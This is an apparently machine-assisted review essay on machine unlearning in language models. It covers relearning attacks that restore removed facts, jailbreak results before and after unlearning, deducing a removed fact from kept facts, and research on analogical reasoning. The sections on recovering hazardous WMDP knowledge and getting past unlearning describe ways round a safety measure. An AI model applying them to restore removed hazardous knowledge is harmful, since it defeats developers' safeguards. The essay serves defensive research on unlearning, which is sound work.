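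A model could hardly have worked out the details of TOFU's authors, so the obvious explanation is that it still stored them, but the percentages probably overstate how much it kept. Another model scored the responses and counted any score above 0.2 as a leak, so a partial answer could count. When people checked ten responses, they agreed with that model on seven. Some prompts also contained part of the information they were meant to extract, so some of the recovered information came from the prompt itself. Giving the same prompts to a model not trained on the two authors would show how much.

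Test scores can also exaggerate recovery. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes six unlearned models that were trained further on material unrelated to the hazardous subjects. WMDP scores rose for five of them, although the models can't have learned the answers from that material. But when the researchers read the responses, only 40 to 47 percent of the recovered answers looked genuine. In the rest, the reasoning contradicted itself or the text was incoherent. A higher score on a multiple-choice test can therefore include answers that reflect neither stored nor rebuilt knowledge. According to Shankar and colleagues, the field still has no standard evaluation that reliably separates suppression from genuine forgetting.

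### Sentences of the same form

Some relearning looks much more like analogy. Models have recovered forgotten facts after training on text that never mentioned them. Until recently, the accepted explanation was that the text and the facts shared a subject. Results from the BLUR benchmark supported this explanation. After a model had unlearned Harry Potter, training on passages about him restored more of the forgotten knowledge than training on passages about wizards in general, which restored more than training on meaningless filler.

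Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that the comparison was uneven, because the larger collections of text also gave the model more training. When they equalised the amount of training, most of the advantage disappeared, and in the Harry Potter test the filler worked about as well as the passages about him. Nobody can infer anything about Harry Potter from filler, so the model can't have rebuilt the answers from it. How much knowledge returned is less certain, because the score measures overlap with the original model's wording, and a model can regain some of its old phrasing without the facts.

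Their main experiment, on TOFU, is cleaner. A model unlearned ten of the invented authors, and the researchers asked for the authors' full names. They compared two kinds of further training. One gave other facts about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form of words as the test questions. To measure likeness of wording between two sentences s₁ and s₂, they used

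similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other, and |s| is a sentence's length. The score runs from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the other facts about the forgotten authors.

Sentences of the same form restored more names with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, even long training on facts about the forgotten authors restored nothing, while training on questions about other authors soon restored the names.

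The forgotten names must still have been in the weights, and harmless sentences with similar wording made them accessible again. The similarity was only in the wording, and a model could not have derived the names by analogy between the cases themselves. TOFU includes an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, born in Kuwait City, and another named Hsiao Yun-Hwa, born in Taipei. By comparing the two, a model might infer that the author from Kuwait probably has an Arabic name, but it couldn't work out which one. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it contained the exact full name.

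Yoon and colleagues offer evidence of how this happens. In the unlearned model, the activations for the forgotten questions were much closer to those for other questions of the same form than to those for facts about the same people. The same was true of the gradients, which are the directions in which training on a text would move the weights. Training on other authors' names therefore changed the model in much the same way as training on the forgotten names would have.

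They also separated the stock phrasing of an answer ("The full name of the author is") from the name that follows, and compared the model's average error L on each:

loss ratio = L(phrasing) / L(name)

The ratio climbed during unlearning, which means the method suppressed the phrasing more than the name. Further training on sentences with the same phrasing reversed this suppression, and the name came back too.

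The best evidence against rebuilding comes from an experiment in which researchers reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that the method couldn't succeed by suppressing one stock phrase. The loss ratio then settled near 1. With enough unlearning, the names no longer returned when the model trained on sentences of the same form, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. If the model had been rebuilding the names by analogy with other authors, rewording probably wouldn't have stopped it, since it still had all the other authors to draw on.

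The account is less convincing outside TOFU. Yoon and colleagues also use it to explain the BLUR results, but the similarity scores there all lie between 0.17 and 0.23. Differences that small can't explain much, and counting changed letters measures sentence form only crudely in varied, natural text.

### The ripple effect

Similarity can also help a developer, because unlearning some harmful answers can suppress others like them. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made two models unlearn the answers to 100 harmful questions, then tested them on 100 different ones. Before unlearning, jailbreaks got harmful answers to more than 70 percent of the new questions. Afterwards, the better methods cut this to under 10 percent against most attacks, although the models had not been trained to unlearn those answers. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect.

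Refusal training generalised to new questions much less well than unlearning. For one model, hand-written jailbreaks worked on 67.8 percent of the new questions with no defence, 54.3 percent after refusal training and 0.8 percent after unlearning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of harmful answers. A jailbreak can disguise a question in many ways, but the harmful answers share steps and stock phrases, and the model's internal representations of them are close together and separate from those of harmless answers. A method that suppresses some harmful answers therefore also suppresses similar ones.

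Weakening similar subjects along with the removed one would leave a model less to rebuild it from, but the effect spread mainly among harmful answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked 100 harmless questions about closely related matters, such as how cash machines work, the two models still gave useful answers to 97 and 99 percent. That is good for users, but a model might use this kind of harmless material to work out what was removed. One model did, however, refuse more harmless questions that merely sounded dangerous, 29.6 percent compared with 4 percent before.

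The effect was weak where harm doesn't depend on specific knowledge. A misleading political article can draw on many different false claims, and a biased ranking of job applicants may not require any forbidden facts. Some requests are harmful only in certain contexts, so the method has no clear answer to suppress for them.

Zhang and colleagues tested their models with prompts and did not retrain them, so the ripple effect may be the spread of suppression rather than of removal. One sign of suppression is that the models had unlearned general openings such as "Here's a plan" when these introduced a harmful answer. Yoon and colleagues found that suppressing stock phrasing leaves the content behind it recoverable. If the ripple effect works partly through shared phrasing, training on similar sentences might reverse it just as widely.

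### Unlearning that is harder to reverse

Later methods have made relearning much harder, at least on this kind of test. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, start from the geometry of a model's activations, which one can picture, for each text, as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Along a few directions in this space, the points for different texts lie far apart. Along most directions they vary little. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly moves the points along the few high-variance directions, and that relearning often reverses over 90 percent of the movement there. They derive an approximate rule for the share that relearning reverses:

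share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² t)

Here σ² is the variance along a direction, t is the amount of retraining and c is a positive constant. If cσ²t equals 3 for a high-variance direction, retraining reverses about 95 percent of the change. The same retraining reverses about 3 percent of the change in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates the changes in the low-variance directions.

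They scored it with Deeb and Roger's test. The original model answered 57.6 percent of the cybersecurity questions in WMDP correctly. MLP Breaking is an existing unlearning method, and CIR is an earlier technique for making unlearning harder to reverse.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% |
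| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

With the best combination, only a few points come back, and general knowledge hardly changes. The MMLU score is 64.7, compared with 65.1 for the original model. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, and MCU does little without it.

This result weakens the claim that unlearning can only hide knowledge superficially. It doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. The split-facts test can't prove removal, and Xiao and colleagues attribute their result to changes that are hard to reverse by retraining, which could leave information in the weights. Still, a model like theirs is better for studying reconstruction than the ones Deeb and Roger tested. If it regained answers when given room to reason, residual knowledge would be a less likely explanation than in those models, though still harder to rule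 out than in a model that never saw the material.

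## Deducing a removed fact from facts that were kept

Logical deduction is the easiest form of rebuilding to study, because anyone can check which facts imply which others. The model doesn't have to make the deduction itself, since a user can question it and deduce the removed fact from its answers.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave deep unlearning its exact definition. They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross), which means that Camila's husband is Xavier. The knowledge base K contains all the facts a model knows, and the rule set R states which facts follow from which. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing more. Now let an unlearning method aimed at a fact k remove a set of facts U. The method deeply unlearns k if and only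 if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

This means nobody can derive k by applying the rules to the remaining facts. A method that removes k but leaves it derivable achieves only superficial unlearning.

### One fact, two derivations

In Wu and colleagues' own example, the fact to remove is that Camila's child is Wyatt Ross. Giving Wyatt a sister, Nora, provides a second way to derive it. Suppose the model knows five facts:

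- Camila's child is Wyatt (the target).
- Camila's husband is Xavier.
- Wyatt's father is Xavier.
- Camila's child is Nora.
- Wyatt's sister is Nora.

The removed fact, that Wyatt is Camila's child, can be deduced in two ways. One uses the rule that a husband's child is also his wife's child, together with the facts that Camila is married to her husband and that he is Wyatt's father. The other uses the rule that the sibling of someone's child is also that person's child, together with the facts that Nora is Camila's child and that Nora is Wyatt's sister. The two deductions have no fact in common.

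Removing only the target therefore doesn't hide it. If the developer also removes the marriage, the model can still derive the target through Nora. Blocking both derivations requires removing one fact from each, so the developer must remove two of the four harmless facts to hide a single fact. The developer can choose which two, but every choice leaves the model unable to answer some harmless question, such as who Camila's husband is.

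Wu and colleagues call a set of removals minimal if it blocks every derivation of the target and the developer can't put any fact back without reopening one. This family has four minimal sets, each containing the target and two other facts. Minimal sets can differ in size. Suppose the model also stores the fact that Nora's father is Xavier, and the developer removes the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier and that Nora is Camila's child. The marriage and the fact about Nora's father still imply that Nora is Camila's child, and because Nora is Wyatt's sister, they imply that Wyatt is too. The developer therefore has to remove the fact about Nora's father as well, which brings the loss to three of the five harmless facts.

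Two scores measure how close a method comes to removing a minimal set M and nothing else. Recall is the share of M that the method removed, where M is the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside M that the model kept.

recall = max over M of |U ∩ M| / |M|

accuracy = |(K \ M) \ U| / |K \ M|

In the five-fact family, a method that removes only the target has a recall of 1/3 and an accuracy of 1. A method that removes the target, the marriage, Wyatt's father and the sister link has a recall of 1, but its accuracy is 1/2 because it removes one of the two facts it could have kept.

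Recall is easy to misread, because a fact with a recall of 0.8 is still fully deducible by the paper's definition. At least one way to derive the fact remains unless a method removes every fact in some minimal set.

### What the early methods achieved

Wu and colleagues invented 100 people spanning four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They invented the data because the real knowledge bases they had looked at were too incomplete. Some listed one country as another's neighbour without listing the reverse. They trained four small models on the invented facts, then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single fact, so that it can't be deduced from the facts that remain, could require removing more than ten facts.

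No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B did best, with an accuracy of 0.77 once recall reached 0.8. In forgetting most of what supported one fact, the model also lost nearly a quarter of what it should have kept. The worst method, Who's Harry Potter, had accuracies between 0.07 and 0.21. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage, so the damage came from removing the supporting facts as well.

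The damage was mostly to facts resembling the target. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces but was only about 0.6 for family relationships. Three of the methods did better on the larger models, perhaps because those models had captured the connections between facts better. Four models from 2024 or earlier, the largest with 8 billion parameters, are weak evidence for a trend.

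The scores describe what someone could deduce from the model's remaining knowledge. Wu and colleagues didn't ask the models to make the deductions themselves. This hardly matters for a family puzzle with two premises, which any user can solve, but it matters a great deal when the derivation is long or hard to find.

### Questions that pass through a removed fact

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearned models with questions that need the forgotten fact only as an intermediate step. For example, if the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a French citizen, a question might ask on which continent he held citizenship, without mentioning France. Besides chains like this one, the benchmark has five other question structures, including eliminating alternatives, reasoning backwards from a false consequence, and asking about someone under another name.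 The facts come from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books.

For six unlearning methods and three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, Qian and colleagues measured the share of the original accuracy that unlearning destroyed:

forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning) / (accuracy before unlearning)

The results depended heavily on the form of the question. With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, forget quality was 59 percent for direct questions and 63.5 percent for chains, but 27.6 percent for backward reasoning. With another method, the model answered backward-reasoning questions better after unlearning than before. A benchmark that tests only direct questions and chains can therefore make a method look much more thorough than it is.

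Qian and colleagues then applied three known recovery methods, none of which gives the model new information. Across all methods and models, the recovery rate was higher on indirect questions than on direct ones in 40 of 54 comparisons. After unlearning by gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B, one recovery method had a recovery rate of 42.4 percent on direct questions and 56.3 percent on indirect ones. Many of the other gaps were only a few points, and for one unlearning method on that model, the rate was higher on direct questions.

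Their explanation is that unlearning suppresses direct recall of a fact but leaves the related facts intact, so the model can reconstruct the removed fact from them. The questions don't establish this. In Wu and colleagues' family example, the kept facts imply the removed one. In the question about Louis Joseph, the removed fact is itself a premise, and his citizenship can't be deduced from the fact that France is in Europe. A model that answers "Europe" has most likely kept his citizenship in its weights, so the answer is evidence of residual knowledge. A continent is also easier to guess than a country, and a question that eliminates alternatives may reveal part of the answer.

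On the benchmark's Wikidata questions, the method that made Llama 3.1 8B forget the most also halved its score on a general reasoning test.

### Cutting the supporting facts

If a model can deduce a removed fact from facts it kept, a developer can try to find those facts and remove as few of them as possible to block the deduction. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, using facts about Harry Potter's world and two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. For example, a model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur is their father.

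The method first searches the model's knowledge for chains of facts connecting the two people. It prompts the model for facts about each person and also decodes names from the model's internal activations, because a model may represent a relevant person without mentioning them. A second model then discards chains that don't support the target fact. The remaining chains form a network in which each link is a fact, weighted by the model's confidence in it. The method finds the network's minimum cut, which is the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal breaks every chain. It therefore tends to remove facts in which the model had low confidence.

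For each model, Wang and colleagues chose as targets the 100 facts with the most supporting chains and compared three forget sets. One contained only the targets, one added every supporting fact the search had found, and one added only the facts in the cut. After unlearning, they scored a chain as fully broken if the model got any fact in it wrong, and otherwise by the proportional fall in the model's confidence in the chain's weakest fact. They also asked the model about 30 nearby facts for each target and counted how many answers stayed the same. The results below are for an unlearning method that lowers the probability of the forgotten answers while training on material to keep.

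| Model | Facts removed | Chains broken | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and all supporting facts | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Targets and minimum cut | 0.583 | 0.844 |

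On Qwen, the cut achieves most of the effect of full removal with far less damage. On Gemma, it leaves many chains of facts from which the model can still deduce the removed fact. But full removal on Gemma, using either of two methods that don't train on material to keep, reduced its scores on nearby facts and on a reasoning test to zero.

The cut removes somewhat more knowledge than the table suggests, because the nearby facts used for the score exclude the ones that support the target. For example, the cut may require the model to forget that Arthur is Ginny's father, but forgetting this doesn't lower the score.

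The cut also protects only against chains that the search has found. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid chains, while a search of a reference network built from the books found 2,794. The protection weakened as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for broken chains fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suspect that the search covered the additional targets less well. A whole hazardous subject would contain far more than 200 facts, and nobody would have an equivalent of the novels from which to build a complete reference network.

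A developer could instead leave the supporting facts alone and interrupt the reasoning. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can reveal forgotten facts there, even when the final answer omits them. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) reports that an earlier method for preventing this made the reasoning break down on at least 95 percent of prompts about the forgotten material, often into endless repetition. Its own method uses a small classifier to check the reasoning sentence by sentence. At the first leak, it discards the rest and steers the model towards saying that it doesn't know. On questions about invented authors, this kept the forgotten facts out of every answer without any breakdown. But the facts stay in the weights, so the method protects only a model that the developer runs. The questions about invented authors also test recall more than deduction. When a model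 deduces a fact, every premise may look harmless, so the classifier would have to recognise the conclusion as it appears.

### Removing everything that leads to a result

Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes using unlearning to test whether AI can make discoveries. An experimenter picks a known result, such as a theorem, and makes a model unlearn it together with its forget-closure. The forget-closure covers every statement and proof of the result, paraphrases, lemmas that imply it, indirect chains of reasoning that lead to it, and other formulations with the same answer. The model then has to derive the result again from only basic axioms and tools, in a form that a proof checker or software tests can verify. Success would be evidence that the model can construct knowledge rather than just recall it.

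The forget-closure of a result is everything that leads to it, unlike the deductive closure of a set of facts, which is everything that follows from them. Taken literally, the forget-closure of a theorem would include the axioms, and removing those would make the task impossible. The experimenter therefore has to decide which steps to remove as lemmas and which to keep as axioms, and this decision largely determines how hard the test is.

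In Wu and colleagues' terms, a model in Yang's test never deeply unlearns the theorem, because the theorem has to stay within the deductive closure of what the model keeps, meaning everything that logically follows from it. A fact in that closure can still be very hard to deduce. The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows the answer. Similarly, a hazardous result could follow from a university textbook and still be beyond a given model for years. Shumailov and colleagues are right that much knowledge is derived from simpler knowledge, but that doesn't establish that a given model can find the derivation.

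Yang's paper reports no experiment but proposes starting with a theorem of moderate difficulty and with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way to find a word in a text. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) have since built an experiment on the idea in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt. Their forget sets contained questions about each target algorithm, not its whole forget-closure, and they acknowledge that unlearning doesn't guarantee complete removal. Nobody appears to have run the full test yet.

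### Hints scattered through the training data

All these defences assume that somebody can list the facts that reveal the target. Critics of filtering fear that the only hints will be fragments scattered over many documents, in which case nobody could list them. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, studied whether models can piece such hints together during training. This is called out-of-context reasoning because the hints never appear together in a prompt, and it is inductive because the model draws its conclusion from many separate observations.

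The best-known task in "Connecting the Dots" gave GPT-3.5 further training on sentences stating the distance or direction between an unnamed place, such as "City 50337", and known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single sentence came close to identifying the place. When asked afterwards to name the city, with no hints in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model was right 56 percent of the time on average. It could also use the city's identity to answer other questions. When asked about typical food there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57 percent.

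In another task, the models were trained on individual coin flips and had to work out how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90 percent confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70 percent or 80 percent of the time. The models often answered wrongly, but those trained on the more biased coin consistently put more probability on the higher bias. From those probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

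In the function task, GPT-3.5 was trained on pairs of inputs and outputs from 19 unnamed arithmetic functions. It could then write definitions for most of the simple ones, such as x + 14, and often work backwards from an output to the input. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In a harder version, the data came from a mixture of two functions, and no label indicated that there was anything to find. The model's descriptions of the pair were poor, though better than chance.

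GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than after training on them. The researchers conclude that the models probably made the inference during training. If so, nobody could have caught it by reading the model's reasoning, because the model doesn't write any out during training.

These results are weaker evidence of rebuilding than they first appear. The model learned that "City 50337" was a new label for Paris, but its weights still contained Paris's location, food and country. A model trained on filtered data would have to form the missing idea itself. The function task comes closer to testing this, because models also inferred functions with unusual constants, such as x + 883, which they had probably not seen often before. However, they had already learned what adding a constant means.

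The training data were also unusually helpful. Nearly every document in the city task was a hint, with about 5,000 for each unnamed place, whereas the hints left by a filter would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues judged that the models of the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were unlikely to piece hints together in situations that matter for safety. Those models are now old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they compared the two, so newer models may well do better still.

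Later work covers more kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2025 finding that models can infer and describe the behaviour they are being trained to show. The paper itself reports that models use facts they read earlier in training for abduction, which means finding the hypothesis that explains some observations. It uses abduction to explain why models come to trust some sources more than others. If a source's statements keep agreeing with other training data, the source's reliability would explain the agreement. A model that can make this inference could give more weight to trustworthy hints that survive a filter, though the experiments were not designed to test that.

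### Why analogy is harder to block

Deduction needs rules that always hold, but few do, even for family relationships. The rule used to deduce that Wyatt is Camila's child fails if she is his stepmother, and the rule about sisters fails for half-sisters. Two more of Wu and colleagues' rules would wrongly count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child. People and models reason with such rules anyway, because the rules are usually right.

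*Do LLMs Really Forget?* therefore drops fixed rules. In one of its examples, a model has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. These make it likely, but not certain, that Mount Fuji is a volcano, since meteorites also make craters. In another example, a model has lost the fact that a certain person runs a company but retains the facts that this person oversees its operations, attends board meetings and signs executive decisions. None of these facts proves that the person runs the company, but each makes it more likely.

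To measure this, the researchers extract the related facts an unlearned model still holds, along with its confidence in each. A separate, stronger model then scores how well those facts support the forgotten one. Unlearning succeeds if the score is no higher than a chosen limit γ:

f(G, e) ≤ γ

Here e is the forgotten fact, G is the network of facts the model kept, and f is the judge's score. Facts that the model held with low confidence still helped the judge considerably, so a developer has to consider far more than the few facts the model holds firmly. But the search for these facts covers only short chains leading from the subject of the forgotten fact to its object.

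An analogy doesn't need such a chain. Suppose a developer removes the name of Wyatt's eldest son, and nothing the model knows about the Ross family implies it. The model also knows of an unrelated family, the Grays, who resemble the Rosses in many ways and always name the eldest son after his grandfather. It may guess that Wyatt's son is called Xavier, after his own grandfather. No fact connects the Grays to the Rosses, so a minimum cut through the Ross family tree would remove nothing. Removing one premise stops a deduction completely, but deleting the Grays' custom would make the guess only a little less convincing, because any other family that follows the custom would suggest the same name.

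## How well language models reason by analogy

To guess the name of Wyatt's son from the Gray family's customs, a reasoner has to think of the Grays, match each Ross to a Gray, apply the Grays' naming custom to the Rosses, and check the result. Psychologists, who studied analogy in people for decades before anyone tested language models on it, call the first two stages retrieval and mapping. A reasoner can be good at one stage and poor at another. Many tests of language models supply the source of the analogy along with the problem, so they don't test retrieval.

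### Which parts of a source carry over

Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, set out rules for mapping and for carrying inferences across. An attribute describes one object, as "yellow" describes the Sun. A relation connects two or more, as "revolves around" connects a planet and the Sun. Write b₁, b₂ and so on for objects in the source, and t₁, t₂ and so on for their counterparts in the target. The reasoner drops the attributes and tries to keep the relations:

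R(b₁, b₂) → R(t₁, t₂)

Some relations hold between other relations. The Sun's attraction causes the planets to revolve, and "causes" connects the two. According to Gentner's systematicity principle, people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system of this kind. With R′ for the higher-order relation:

R′(R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)) → R′(R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₃, t₄))

Gentner gives the example of explaining why a warm house cools in winter by saying "heat is like water". A listener may know that a vessel of water has a lid and that puncturing the vessel makes the water flow out. The lid could correspond to the roof, but the listener can't infer anything from that match. The puncture is part of a causal chain, so the listener applies the whole chain to the house and infers that heat flows out through gaps.

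These rules depend only on how knowledge of the source is organised, not on whether the result is true. Gentner defends this by arguing that an analogy could never teach anything new if the reasoner accepted only conclusions that already seemed plausible. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, therefore calls the statements that a reasoner carries across "candidate inferences". The mapping provides no way to distinguish true inferences from false ones. For example, a reasoner might wrongly carry over the shut-in bishop from the French Defence to the Caro-Kann.

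On this account, near and far analogies differ by degree. Two star systems share relations and most attributes, so comparing them is ordinary similarity. The comparison becomes more of an analogy when the things compared still share relations but fewer attributes. Objects that share attributes but no relations, such as the Sun and a sunflower, only look alike. The matching sentence forms that restored forgotten names in TOFU were roughly this kind of superficial likeness.

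People recall near analogies easily because these share objects as well as relations with the problem at hand. Near analogies are less useful for finding principles, since so much matches that it is hard to tell which parts matter. Far analogies are harder to notice but more revealing. If language models resembled people in this, a model that had lost one subject would mostly draw on neighbouring subjects, which is the easier case for a developer to handle.

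### The fortress and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) measured how often people draw an analogy from a distant source. Students read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass safely but a large force would set off the mines. The general divides the army into small groups, which take different roads and reach the fortress at the same time.

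The students then tried to solve a medical problem in which a patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through, while weaker rays harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

| Fortress story | Tumour problem |
|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Army | Rays |
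| Fortress | Tumour |
| A large force on one road sets off the mines | A strong ray along one path destroys healthy tissue |
| Small groups converge from several roads | Weak rays converge from several directions |

The story and the medical problem do not match exactly. The mines would destroy the army itself, whereas the rays would destroy the tissue around their target. The story also mentions many roads, but the medical problem does not mention many paths, so the solver has to think of them.

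In one of the experiments, 76 percent of students who read the story and a hint to use it proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of students who read no story. Gick and Holyoak also wrote a version in which the general sends the same small groups down the same roads, but to stage a parade. With that story, the figure fell to 49 percent. A source is less useful when its problem differs from the target's, even if its solution is the same.

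The hint mattered a great deal. In another experiment, students memorised three stories, supposedly for a test of recall, and then tried the tumour problem. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 solved it. Of the 15 who received no hint, 3 solved it, and 2 of those gave only partial solutions and said they had not considered using the stories. Both groups had recalled the fortress story equally well, so forgetting can't explain the difference. The groups were small, but more students also solved the problem after a hint in a follow-up where no other story competed with the fortress story. In that experiment, 43 percent had solved it before the hint and 76 percent had by the end.

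Novick and Holyoak (1991) explain that if people do better with a hint than without one, retrieval is one part of the task they have trouble doing on their own. Bauernschmidt's *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* replicated the effect of the hint. Most people can map a distant source and draw the inference once somebody points to it, but few think of the source themselves.

People can also draw the wrong inference from an analogy. In another experiment, the students had to invent their own plans for capturing the fortress, and 24 suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road. Ten of those 24 then suggested spreading the radiation over time, compared with 3 of the other 21. That would not work, because each dose affects the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. The students had to report every idea, including ones they rejected, so the results don't show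 how many thought it would work.

A language model's training data contains far more possible sources than any student has encountered, but that doesn't guarantee the model will retrieve the right one. The students had memorised the fortress story minutes earlier and still didn't use it. When an experimenter puts the source into the prompt, the model receives something like the students' hint. If it then recovers removed knowledge, it has done the mapping and the inference, but the experimenter chose the source.

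### The dispute over altered alphabets

The first prominent evidence that language models could reason by analogy came from Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak (of the fortress experiments) and Hongjing Lu, in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2023). They gave GPT-3 and 57 students puzzles such as "If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?" Most people answer i j k m. Harder versions reverse the order of the letters, double them or replace them with numbers. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of letter puzzle, and it also did well at filling in the missing entry in grids of digits. Webb and his co-authors concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without training for these tasks.

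Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on familiar material, because the ordinary alphabet and puzzles about it appear often in its training text. This objection matters for removed knowledge because a model that rebuilds a missing subject by reasoning has to handle material that differs from what it trained on.

GPT-3 did worse when Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, scrambled the puzzles' alphabet and also made the letters move by two places instead of one. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a broader version with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and more than 250 people. They used made-up alphabets of symbols or reordered between 2 and 20 letters of the ordinary alphabet. If b and u change places, for example, a u c d becomes a u c e. On simple puzzles, people did well with any alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell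 sharply. On complex puzzles, people and models did badly even with the ordinary alphabet.

The other tests gave mixed results. Moving the missing entry of a digit grid away from its usual bottom-right corner greatly reduced the models' performance but did not affect people's. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected either. When the task was to choose which of two stories was analogous to a third, the order of the options affected the models' choices but not people's.

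Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered Hodel and West and an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that a scrambled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy, since the solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and that language models count badly. When they let a version of GPT-4 write and run code to look up the positions, it did about as well as people, including on a second, newly invented alphabet. Of its remaining errors, 46 percent followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39 percent that Lewis and Mitchell had reported for people.

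The reply shows that GPT-4 could usually find the right rule, but it doesn't show that counting caused the failures. The version without code had to give only its answer, while the version with code could also write out its reasoning, so either the code or the written reasoning might explain the improvement. Counting also doesn't explain the digit grid results well, because moving the missing entry doesn't give the model any more to count. And Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually say which letter came next in a new alphabet, which is all that the simplest puzzles require.

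Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out step-by-step prompting and models trained to reason. Their results therefore describe how early models, now long out of date, performed when they had to answer immediately. The same restriction makes WMDP a poor test of whether a model can rebuild removed knowledge. The dispute still shows that a model can fail an analogy task because it lacks a more basic skill, and that a tool can supply that skill without supplying the analogy.

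### How a network carries a relation across

*The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) looked inside the networks as they completed analogies such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. The researchers kept only cases in which the model already knew who wrote both books and couldn't get the answer without the first pair. A wrong answer therefore meant that the model had failed to complete the analogy, not that it lacked the facts.

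In three open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the relation ("author of") usually appeared in the activations for the second and third names when the model answered correctly, but was often missing when it answered incorrectly. The attributes of the people and books were present either way.

A model could have the relation and still fail to apply it. Lee and colleagues took analogies that a model had got wrong and replaced the first pair with one that had worked elsewhere for the same relation. This corrected 32 to 38 percent of them. For the rest, they copied the model's activations for the second name onto the word "as", which corrected a further 26 to 38 percent. In those cases, the model had evidently formed the relation but failed to pass it on. The second range is a best case because the researchers report the combination of layers that worked best. By contrast, people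 tend to find it hard to identify the relation but fairly easy to apply it.

Lee and colleagues also gave models a story and asked which of two others was analogous to it. The wrong option shared many nouns with the original. To see which words a model treated as counterparts, the researchers looked for pairs in which each word's activations were closer to the other's than to those of any other word in the opposite story:

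alignment = (number of mutual best matches) / min(m, n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two stories in tokens. When a model chose correctly, the original aligned better with the analogous story than with the decoy. In one example, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When the model chose wrongly, the decoy aligned about as well as the analogous story, or better. Shared vocabulary can therefore lead a model to choose a bad source.

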